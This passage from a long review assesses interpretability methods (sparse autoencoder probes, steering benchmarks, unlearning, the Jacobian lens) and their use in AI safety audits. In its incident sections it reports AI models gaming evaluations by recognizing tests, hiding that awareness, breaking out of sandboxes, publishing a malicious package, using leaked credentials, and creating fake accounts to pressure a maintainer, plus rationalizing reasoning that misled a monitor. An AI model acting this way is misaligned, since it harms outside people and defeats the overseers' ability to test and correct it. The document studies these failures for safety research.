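The probes had to tell whether a user was asking the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 for help with something harmful. The team trained them on about 4,000 prompts. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

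The score was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 entries did very well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

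Part of the reason seems to be that the SAE discarded information about harmful intent that the model represents. In another experiment, the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUC by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the same kind of contest on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used Gemma 2 and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1.

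One of the questions was whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". The researchers ran each sentence through Gemma and recorded the activation at the last token. They passed that activation through an SAE with about 131,000 entries, kept the entries whose average strength differed most between sentences with and without the phrase, and trained a probe on those. A single entry, which another AI model had described as "mentions of living rooms", reached an AUC of 0.99.

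They then translated the test sentences into French, and the entry's AUC fell to 0.64. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the entry was less active in all of them than in English, and not active at all in French. The entry's description was accurate for the text it was based on, but an auditor would have expected the entry to cover living rooms in any language.

To compare methods fairly across all the datasets, the researchers asked whether someone who already has five ordinary kinds of probe would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, this person picks the probe that does best on one set of examples, then scores it on another. Using separate sets matters because researchers can choose among many SAEs. If the scores of ten equally good probes differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest-scoring probe will look about 0.015 better than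 it is.

With plenty of balanced data, the person would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on the second set would fall slightly. SAE probes didn't help when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. They had no overall advantage when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse on eight datasets with altered test examples, such as the French sentences.

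Anthropic had earlier reported a small win for SAE probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Its probes used each SAE feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to read. The lead researchers wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they had wanted SAEs to win, but each promising result disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

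"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" compared eight sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Developers intended several of these designs to reconstruct activations more accurately, so a research program that tracked reconstruction error would have recorded much more progress over those 14 months than one that tracked probe performance.

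### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen or so methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. The detection task was to identify whether a passage contained a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The steering task was to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an ordinary request.

Another AI model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 for the other two gets 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2), or 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method can't win by making the model just repeat "Golden Gate Bridge".

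| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE entry chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
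| LoRA, fine-tuning a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |

The concepts came from the labels of the SAEs' own entries, so the SAEs should have had a suitable entry for each concept. Much of their poor detection performance was due to the labels. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the entry, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scored almost as high, so the improved AUC is weak evidence that the SAE had captured anything beyond vocabulary.

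Choosing entries this way did not improve steering. Prompting steered far better than every method that changed activations, partly because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The comparison with ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed, is more worrying for SAEs. ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction for each concept, but it scored more than three times as high as the SAEs, so one direction can evidently steer these models fairly well. The ordinary probe steered worse than the SAEs, which shows that a direction that is excellent for detecting a concept can be nearly useless for controlling it.

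Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They labeled entries of Gemma's SAEs using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics. An entry got the label "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. They also preferred entries that were estimated to affect the output strongly, and kept the 50 best entry-label matches. For several forums, the steering scores were close to LoRA's score in AxBench. Prompting still did better overall, but its lead in how well answers included the concept mostly disappeared.

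This shows that some SAE entries steer much better than AxBench suggested. It doesn't show that SAEs have caught up with fine-tuning, because the two scores cover different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that matched an entry best, whereas AxBench had sampled its concepts without checking how well the entries worked. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Someone who needs to steer a model toward a particular concept may not find it among the 50. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it for research more than for products.

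### Making a model forget

If an SAE separates a model's knowledge into distinct features, suppressing a few of them should remove a dangerous subject and leave the rest intact. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models, starting with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, to exclude most lucky guesses. This left 172 questions for the older model.

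The researchers looked for entries that were often active on texts about bioweapons and rarely on Wikipedia. Setting these entries to zero had no useful effect, so they forced an entry to a negative value whenever it became active. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, lowering a single entry for natural selection and adaptation to about −20 moved the model from over 99% confidence in the right answer to over 99% confidence in a wrong one.

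The competitor was RMU, a method that fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on dangerous text while preserving them elsewhere. The two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. Suppressing SAE entries did more harm to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but it seemed to do less harm to the prediction of ordinary web text. SAEs lost more narrowly here than in AxBench. Suppressing entries also leaves the knowledge in the model's weights, so it would protect a model that people reach through a company's servers but not one they can download.

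*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) disputes the pessimistic verdict. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive SAEs to make forgetting more selective. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examines how large the dictionary should be, a question Farrell and colleagues had left open.

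### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In all of these contests, someone named the concept in advance. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains the SAEs' losses. Anyone who knows the concept can collect examples of it and train a probe directly. An SAE is valuable when nobody knows which concept matters, because it supplies a long list of candidates to search.

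One example is a study of which news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the dictionary entries that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model for ideas or older methods of text analysis did, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Unreliable entries do less harm here than in a probe, because researchers can check each hypothesis against the headlines and discard the SAE afterward.

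A second example comes from Anthropic's circuit tracing. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A "rabbit" feature was already active at the end of that line, so the model seemed to be planning the rhyme before it started the second line. Experiments on the model supported this. A probe for "rabbit" could have shown the same thing, but nobody would have had a reason to train one.

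Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an SAE with language models as ways to discover how chatbots' answers differ. They ran documents through Llama 3.3 and used an SAE with about 65,000 entries to record which concepts each document contained. They then looked for entries that were active more often in one chatbot's answers than in the others'. The differences they found this way were larger on average than those proposed by language models that read the answers directly, and the language models cost two to eight times as much. For example, they found that Grok 4 pointed out ambiguities in questions more often than nine other leading models.

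They also planted ten texts with odd combinations of traits, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE recovered the combinations, while a language model found them in only some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) then eliminated much of this lead by improving the language-model method, which lists differences between pairs of answers, groups similar ones and summarizes each group. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares it with an SAE method on three pairs of models. The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts and found equally interesting differences. They differed mainly in their descriptions, which were more abstract from the language-model method, while the SAE method tended to pick out particular tokens or punctuation. For two versions of Google's Gemini, the language-model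 method found that one used more tables, while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language-model method detected that a fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

Neither method discovered one model's hidden assumption that its users were women, because the assumption rarely affected its answers. This suggests a limit to what we can learn about interpretability from such contests. In both studies, the SAE was attached to a separate model that only read the text, so it analyzed text without examining anything inside the chatbots being compared. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have exposed the assumption. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) examines internals, using crosscoders to look for differences between models with different designs.

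SAEs have also helped researchers find faults in their own data. The DeepMind team noticed that an SAE entry responding to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the problem before training its ordinary probes, so the SAE had improved the probes' score. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults with SAEs, then showed that ordinary probes could reveal them too. They did find one apparent advantage for SAEs in a standard grammar dataset, where about a quarter of the labels disagreed with the majority view of three AI models. On those sentences, a single SAE entry was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, probably because it had less capacity to learn the errors.

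### What a loss says about the program

Defenders of SAEs are right that supervised methods start with an advantage. As Peng and colleagues point out, an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so a probe with enough good examples should do at least as well without the SAE. This explains why SAEs lose when data is plentiful and familiar, but not why they also lose when examples are scarce or the text changes, where researchers had expected them to help.

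The DeepMind team came to doubt that even a perfect dictionary would have won its contest. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and people may disagree about where it begins. If so, the loss is weak evidence about whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses. This objection applies less to the reconstruction experiment, which showed that the SAEs were missing information the task required.

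Some defenders say that interpretability also produces understanding, which contests over probes or steering don't measure. Critics reply that a major advance in understanding should be useful somewhere. Smith and colleagues did not consider any single failure decisive, but wrote that if SAEs were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios where they beat baselines". The defense is strongest when the understanding leads to a prediction that can fail, which a dictionary whose labels merely sound plausible does not provide. For example, researchers could test the claim that Haiku plans its rhymes by changing the planned word and seeing whether the line changed.

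To illustrate with invented numbers how much a series of losses should count, suppose that a decomposition into real features would lose any one contest 70% of the time and a worthless one 95% of the time. Someone who starts at even odds should lower the probability that the decomposition is real to 42% after one loss and to 23% after four independent losses. But the four main contests all used Gemma models, and most of the dictionaries came from one published family, so the contests were not independent and the drop should be smaller. On the same assumptions, one clear win would multiply the odds by six, so a few solid discoveries could outweigh several losses if they hold up against a strong competing method.

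These results are also stronger evidence about SAEs than about looking inside models in general. The ordinary probe that almost perfectly detected harmful requests also reads activations, and the DeepMind team, which cut back its SAE research partly because of this contest, saw such probes as a way to monitor advanced models with little compute. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), who worked on AxBench, could not point to a safety success for interpretability. If responsible for judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial behavioral testing in the near term, but would also invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

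## Use on released models and real incidents

Benchmark contests show how well a tool does on a task researchers picked for it. A laboratory that pays for interpretability research also wants to know whether looking inside a real model has ever changed what the laboratory knew about the model or did with it. Most of the published cases come from Anthropic. A single direction in activation space was enough in the clearest case. In the most serious cases, researchers found weak hints in the model's internals and got most of their evidence from other methods.

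### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran the model through its existing alignment tests, which look for harmful or dishonest behavior. The measured rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%, because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

More tests of the same kind would not have shown how the model behaves in situations it does not treat as tests, which is what Anthropic wanted to know. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, one can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of situations like those tested, but that limit applies only to situations the model treats as tests.

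Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore used steering to make Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. The simplest way to find a direction for a property is to average the model's activations on texts that have the property, do the same for similar texts that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. When the team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of the tests. Directions taken from SAEs did not work better than directions found with this simple method.

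The 8% does not predict how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Steering removed only part of the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so the rate might have been higher with no suspicion at all. The figure could also be too high, because subtracting any large direction disturbs a model. Researchers can check for this by trying random directions of the same size. It is harder to rule out that a direction separating tests from real situations also carries some of the model's general caution, in which case losing that caution would explain part of the rise. Still, Anthropic learned before the release that its 0% did not measure alignment, though it released the model anyway.

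A laboratory could instead write tests that the model can't recognize as tests. Writing such tests gets harder as models improve, while subtracting a direction takes very little compute.

### Thoughts that a model doesn't write down

Sonnet 4.5's successors also recognized tests, and did not always mention it. Transformer's news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools indicated Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it in its scratchpad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says this awareness was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information. Auditors most need natural behavior in those scenarios, and nobody could have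 obtained the 29% figure by reading the transcripts.

The true share behind the 29% figure depends on how often the tools are wrong. If they detect 60% of real suspicions and raise false alarms in 5% of the other transcripts, the true share is (0.29 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 44%. With the same detection rate and false alarms in 20% of the other transcripts, it is about 23%. Either share would be reason enough to distrust a good behavioral score, and public accounts have used the 29% figure mainly to warn against trusting such scores. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control of such models should rely less on testing before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview includes opaque reasoning and secret keeping among the capabilities relevant to the model's risk.

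A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, has been informative because a transformer has a fixed number of layers to work with on each token. For a long chain of steps, it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The chain of thought becomes less informative if models learn to do more steps between one word and the next, or if training rewards reasoning that merely looks good. Anthropic tries hard to avoid training on the chain of thought, out of concern that this teaches a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that a fraction of the company's training runs had done so by accident. A tool that can read a model's unwritten reasoning becomes more useful to auditors as the model writes less of it down.

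### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic published a tool of this kind in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a list of words. The activation makes the model more likely to say these words at some point, though it may not say any of them in the case being examined.

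The method starts by working out how a tiny change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the model's final-layer activations, on the same token and on every later one. For changes this small, a table of numbers called a Jacobian describes the relationship completely.

The Jacobian for one prompt mixes two things: the model's general readiness to talk about a concept, and the use it is making of the concept in that prompt. To isolate the first, Gurnee and colleagues take an average over token positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text:

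J(ℓ) = E[∂**h**(final, t′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, t)], with t′ at or after t

Here **h**(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ on token t. Suppose an activation represents a spider. In one prompt out of 100, which asks about legs, it raises the score of the word "eight" by 5. In 30 of the 100 prompts, it raises the score of "spider" by 1. The average effects over all 100 prompts are 0.05 for "eight" and 0.30 for "spider", so the averaged table connects the activation to the concept's name rather than to one particular use of the concept.

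To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and treat the result as if it had come from the final layer:

lens(**h**) = softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) **h**))

W is the model's table for turning final activations into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The readout is the list of most probable tokens. The older logit lens skips the multiplication by J(ℓ), which amounts to assuming that every layer represents things in the same way. Once researchers have the averages, a J-lens reading takes far less computation than an NLA explanation, which requires generating several hundred tokens for each activation.

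### What the lens finds

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied the word "crookedly", the J-lens readout changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven", although no arithmetic appeared in the output. In another experiment, the model had to think of a sport and name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when the researchers swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

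Gurnee and colleagues then split the model's representation of each concept into two parts, one that a few J-lens directions could express and the remainder. They used each part, at equal strength, to swap one concept for another. The new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-lens part and 5% with the remainder. With pure J-lens directions, it did so in 88%.

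The J-lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance in these representations. It never contained more than 10% of the variance in activations generally, which means a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of roughly 0.9 or worse. The J-lens is therefore a very poor dictionary by reconstruction error, but it captures most of what the model relies on to report what it is thinking about.

Anthropic also tried the lens in safety audits. It found words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" when the model's output expressed none of these ideas. In two models with planted problems, it found words that hinted at those problems. Sometimes the readout included "fake" or "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could bring out misbehavior that otherwise stayed hidden. This resembles the Sonnet 4.5 result, but the directions came from a general-purpose tool instead of one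 that researchers had built to find evaluation awareness.

The lens names only concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that the lens finds the variables a model is using but not the circuits that compute them. The review concludes that the lens is finding something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact explanations.

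The J-lens may not work at all on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the logit lens on two sizes of GPT-2. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one, where the J-lens was ahead only once, with a rank of 220 against 221. This result and Gurnee and colleagues' could both be right, since they used far larger models and found that silent thinking tended to show up more often as models grew. They also say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, somewhat less reliably. Part of what the J-lens finds was therefore already available from a very simple tool.

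In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The original gives every token position equal weight, but some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard bad clusters. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words and borrows a correction from the R-lens. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses, the R-lens changes the gradient computation but not the model's outputs, and gives cleaner readings in early layers.

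The result is still one table per layer, so J-lens users can switch to it without changing anything else. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that across their evaluations it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They present this as preliminary, and their short update gives no figures for the gain.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines three such incidents in depth and a fourth more briefly. In each, the model had to hack an invented target and retrieve a secret piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

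Claude Mythos 5 damaged Anthropic's confidence the most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Its chain of thought repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic at first took that reasoning at face value, and in July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

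The evidence came from several methods:

| Method | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Evidence the model judged to be real, during the incident and when it saw each item alone | 1% and 79% |
| Black-box | Answers admitting possible harm, to an ordinary question and to a "private" one | 13% and 27% |
| Black-box | Reasoning that the target might be real, before and after researchers added signs of reality | About 11% and 88% |
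| Black-box | Actions outside the sandbox in the same experiment | About 45% in both cases |
| White-box (T-lens) | Positions with signs of uncertainty, in control text and where the model called its environment simulated | 8.2% and 11.6% |
| White-box (NLA) | Actions the model called simulated for which the NLA indicated a real environment | 44 of 234 (19%) |
| White-box (NLA) | Reassuring answers with repeated signs of rationalization | 103 of 2,430 (4%) |

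The T-lens, or template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. It found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" where the model's writing expressed no doubt. The NLA gave more vivid results. For instance, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout, the NLA described a real Stripe page having loaded.

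If these readings are right, the model's internals contained doubts that the transcript did not. But the difference in the T-lens results is small, and NLAs often make things up. Anthropic also does not report how often an NLA gives the same indication when the environment really is simulated, so there is no base rate to compare with the 19%. The signs of rationalization also have an innocent explanation, since a model writing an argument for continuing is "building a justification for continuing" whether or not it believes the argument. Anthropic calls the white-box results weakly suggestive but inconclusive on their own.

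The second incident involved an unreleased research model. The NLA consistently signaled rationalization at one point in the transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise the tools found no hidden belief that the environment was real, which is slight evidence that the model was honest. Anthropic also asked the model whether it would attack a target it knew to be real. In 210 answers the model said no but carried on with its task, and 10 of these contained stable signs of rationalization. There were no such signs in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

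That is the right kind of comparison, but the comparison group may be very small. Only 15 other answers to the same question said no. If those were the whole group, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signal in them even if rationalization were equally common there.

Investigating the third incident required no white-box tools. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. Researchers tested this by adding a notice that access was not permitted. The share of replays in which the model acted against the company fell from 69% to 23%, and a more forceful notice brought it to zero. The fourth incident has had only a preliminary assessment, based on the model's reasoning and its answers to questions.

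It is hard to find a decision that depended on the white-box results. By August 31, while the interpretability analysis was still under way, Anthropic had paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, strengthened its sandboxes and built a classifier to stop escape attempts as they happen. It later added similar scenarios to its pre-release tests and expanded its alignment training. The case for more training rested on a behavioral comparison, in which a version of Mythos 5 with more alignment training averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the final model averaged about 4.1.

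### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A separate incident occurred during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

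AISI's investigators could study the model's behaviour without knowing what it privately believed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This contradiction is easier to interpret than an NLA description. The investigators recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that its surroundings are simulated. AISI has since tightened its security and no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

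One dispute about the incident depends on what happens inside the models. Newer Claude models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement. Steering, as used on Sonnet 4.5, could help settle this. If researchers suppressed that awareness and the attacks returned, better training would be the less likely explanation.

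The experiment would be harder than it was for Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better when it recognized a test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the break-ins, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when their output described the environment as fake. Researchers would have to suppress the idea that someone is checking the model's conduct without also suppressing the idea that the people involved aren't real, because the two seem to have opposite effects on behavior.

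### How far Anthropic trusts white-box monitoring

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about edited transcripts and interpretability results, which are sensitive to implementation details and leave more room for interpretation. When the NLA and the T-lens indicate similar concepts, it considers this meaningful evidence that the activations contained them. Anthropic thus places the most trust in the methods that rely on a model's honesty, and its mistake in July came from believing what the model wrote.

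One of Anthropic's automated monitors made the same mistake on the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This black-box change largely fixed the kind of failure that people hope white-box monitoring will catch. It would not have helped with the research model, whose actions looked harmless to the monitor until the model wrote about the harm.

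Simpler uses of activations are further along. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity classifiers from three of its newer models on the three main incidents, using what it calls probe scores for the models' actions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session. Such probes can detect hacking, but they don't show whether a model believes its victim is real. Anthropic had switched the classifiers off for the original tests, as is standard, because they would have blocked the exercise.

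### What real cases can measure

This measure is the closest to the purpose of the research, because nobody planted the problems and the developer needed the answers. Selective reporting can also distort it more easily than the other measures. Developers choose which cases to describe, and they seldom report how often they looked inside a model and learned nothing. If white-box tools made a difference in one audit out of 20, a laboratory that ran 60 audits would have three successes to publish, and readers couldn't tell them from three successes in four attempts.

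These cases also lack a control group, because no second team audited Sonnet 4.5 or investigated the break-ins with the same time and resources but without white-box tools. For Mythos 5, the table above gives a rough substitute, and the table's black-box results alone would have supported much the same diagnosis.

Anthropic writes that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Tools that read activations can't make up for a missing exercise, because they only show what a model computes in situations that somebody has run.

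None of these cases needed a complete decomposition of the model, either. They used a subtracted direction, an averaged linear map, a comparison with typical activations, and a second model that writes descriptions. Years of basic research arguably taught people to look for concepts as directions, which is a fair reason to have funded that work. But it gives little reason to expect that a full list of features would have told Anthropic more about Mythos 5.

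Outside access would make this evidence more useful. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the four break-ins. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. For interpretability, a laboratory could write down its conclusion and planned decision before anyone examines a model's activations, then publish how often either changed.

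## Tests that critics and defenders have proposed

A laboratory can also adopt a kill criterion, a commitment made in advance to end or redirect its whole interpretability program if a named result occurs. A usable criterion must specify a result that outsiders can observe, a threshold, a date and a consequence. Critics and defenders of interpretability have proposed tests for years, but none of the best-known ones includes all four.

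Suppose a laboratory announces that it will move three quarters of its interpretability team to other safety work if its white-box tools miss a target. By the end of 2027, the tools must detect at least five percentage points more planted problems than black-box methods do, with the same hours and false alarm rate. Without the threshold, the team could call a gain of half a point a success. Without the date, it could always ask for one more year, and without the consequence, it could miss the target and carry on as before. If outsiders couldn't observe the result, the team would decide whether it had met a target that its own jobs depended on.

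### Casper's ten predictions

On May 5, 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out on May 21, and Casper scored it the same day in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024). The full list is on the prediction-market site Manifold, under *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

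| What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people check whether the text that activates a feature looks coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2. Strengthen or weaken hand-picked features to test what they do | 95% | Yes |
| 3. Give a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
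| 5. Show that a model running through its SAE loses abilities that the SAE's training data didn't exercise | 20% | No |
| 6. Find and fix a harmful behavior that the SAE's training data contained, competitively with other methods | 25% | No |
| 7. Find and fix a new fault that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| 8. Detect anomalies such as jailbreaks from a high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
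| 9. Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| 10. Make arbitrary edits, chosen without first looking for convenient features | 5% | No |

For each prediction with probability *p*, the paper gained 1 − *p* points if it did what was predicted and lost *p* points if it did not. It gained 0.26 points from the three successes and lost 1.00 from the seven failures, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of predicted things the paper did (3) minus the number Casper expected (3.74).

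Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed, but the score is weak evidence of that. If the predictions were independent, Casper's probabilities imply a 33% chance that none of the last seven would come true. The combination of results in the table was the most likely one, at about 25%.

The list is more useful as a statement of what Casper wanted. Researchers had already done things like the first three, which could not show that SAEs compete with other techniques. When a commenter suggested that Anthropic's steering experiments were a practical task, Casper replied that the researchers had chosen their edits after seeing which features looked promising and had not compared the results with any other method. A fair test would start from a fixed list of edits. Casper admitted that such comparisons are hard, because training an SAE takes a lot of compute before anyone can make an edit.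 Another commenter defended the paper for showing that the method scales to a large model, which independent researchers could not have tested.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz then turned the list into a Manifold market on whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten by May 26, 2025, on a model roughly as capable as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to no. Since the first three had already happened, a yes required five of the seven hard ones, so SAEs could have produced four impressive successes and the market would still have resolved to no. Casper had also noted that the fourth and fifth would not really be interpretability even if they worked. No laboratory had promised to act on the result.

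A better criterion would use only the sixth and seventh predictions, which are closest to what an auditor needs, and require success on one of them against a strong competing method. The later tests of probing, steering and unlearning included many of the comparisons Casper had asked for, and SAEs did worse than the competing methods in most of them.

### Arguments from complexity and from the record

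Casper thought SAEs might still prove useful, but Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They describe large models as complex systems whose behavior comes from many weak interactions. On this view, researchers shouldn't expect to explain a model by working up from its neurons, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule.

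Their second argument is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph captured what the model does, someone could presumably have built a far simpler model instead. A short explanation also omits the rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones.

The argument about length holds only if somebody has to grasp the whole explanation at once. A programmer can fix a bug in a million-line program by finding the few lines that matter, and an auditor might do the same with a model. Potts adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living cells, which biologists still study. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, since current dictionaries do worst on rare concepts and unusual text.

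The article, published by AI Frontiers, also lists methods that raised hopes and then disappointed:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that some of them barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.
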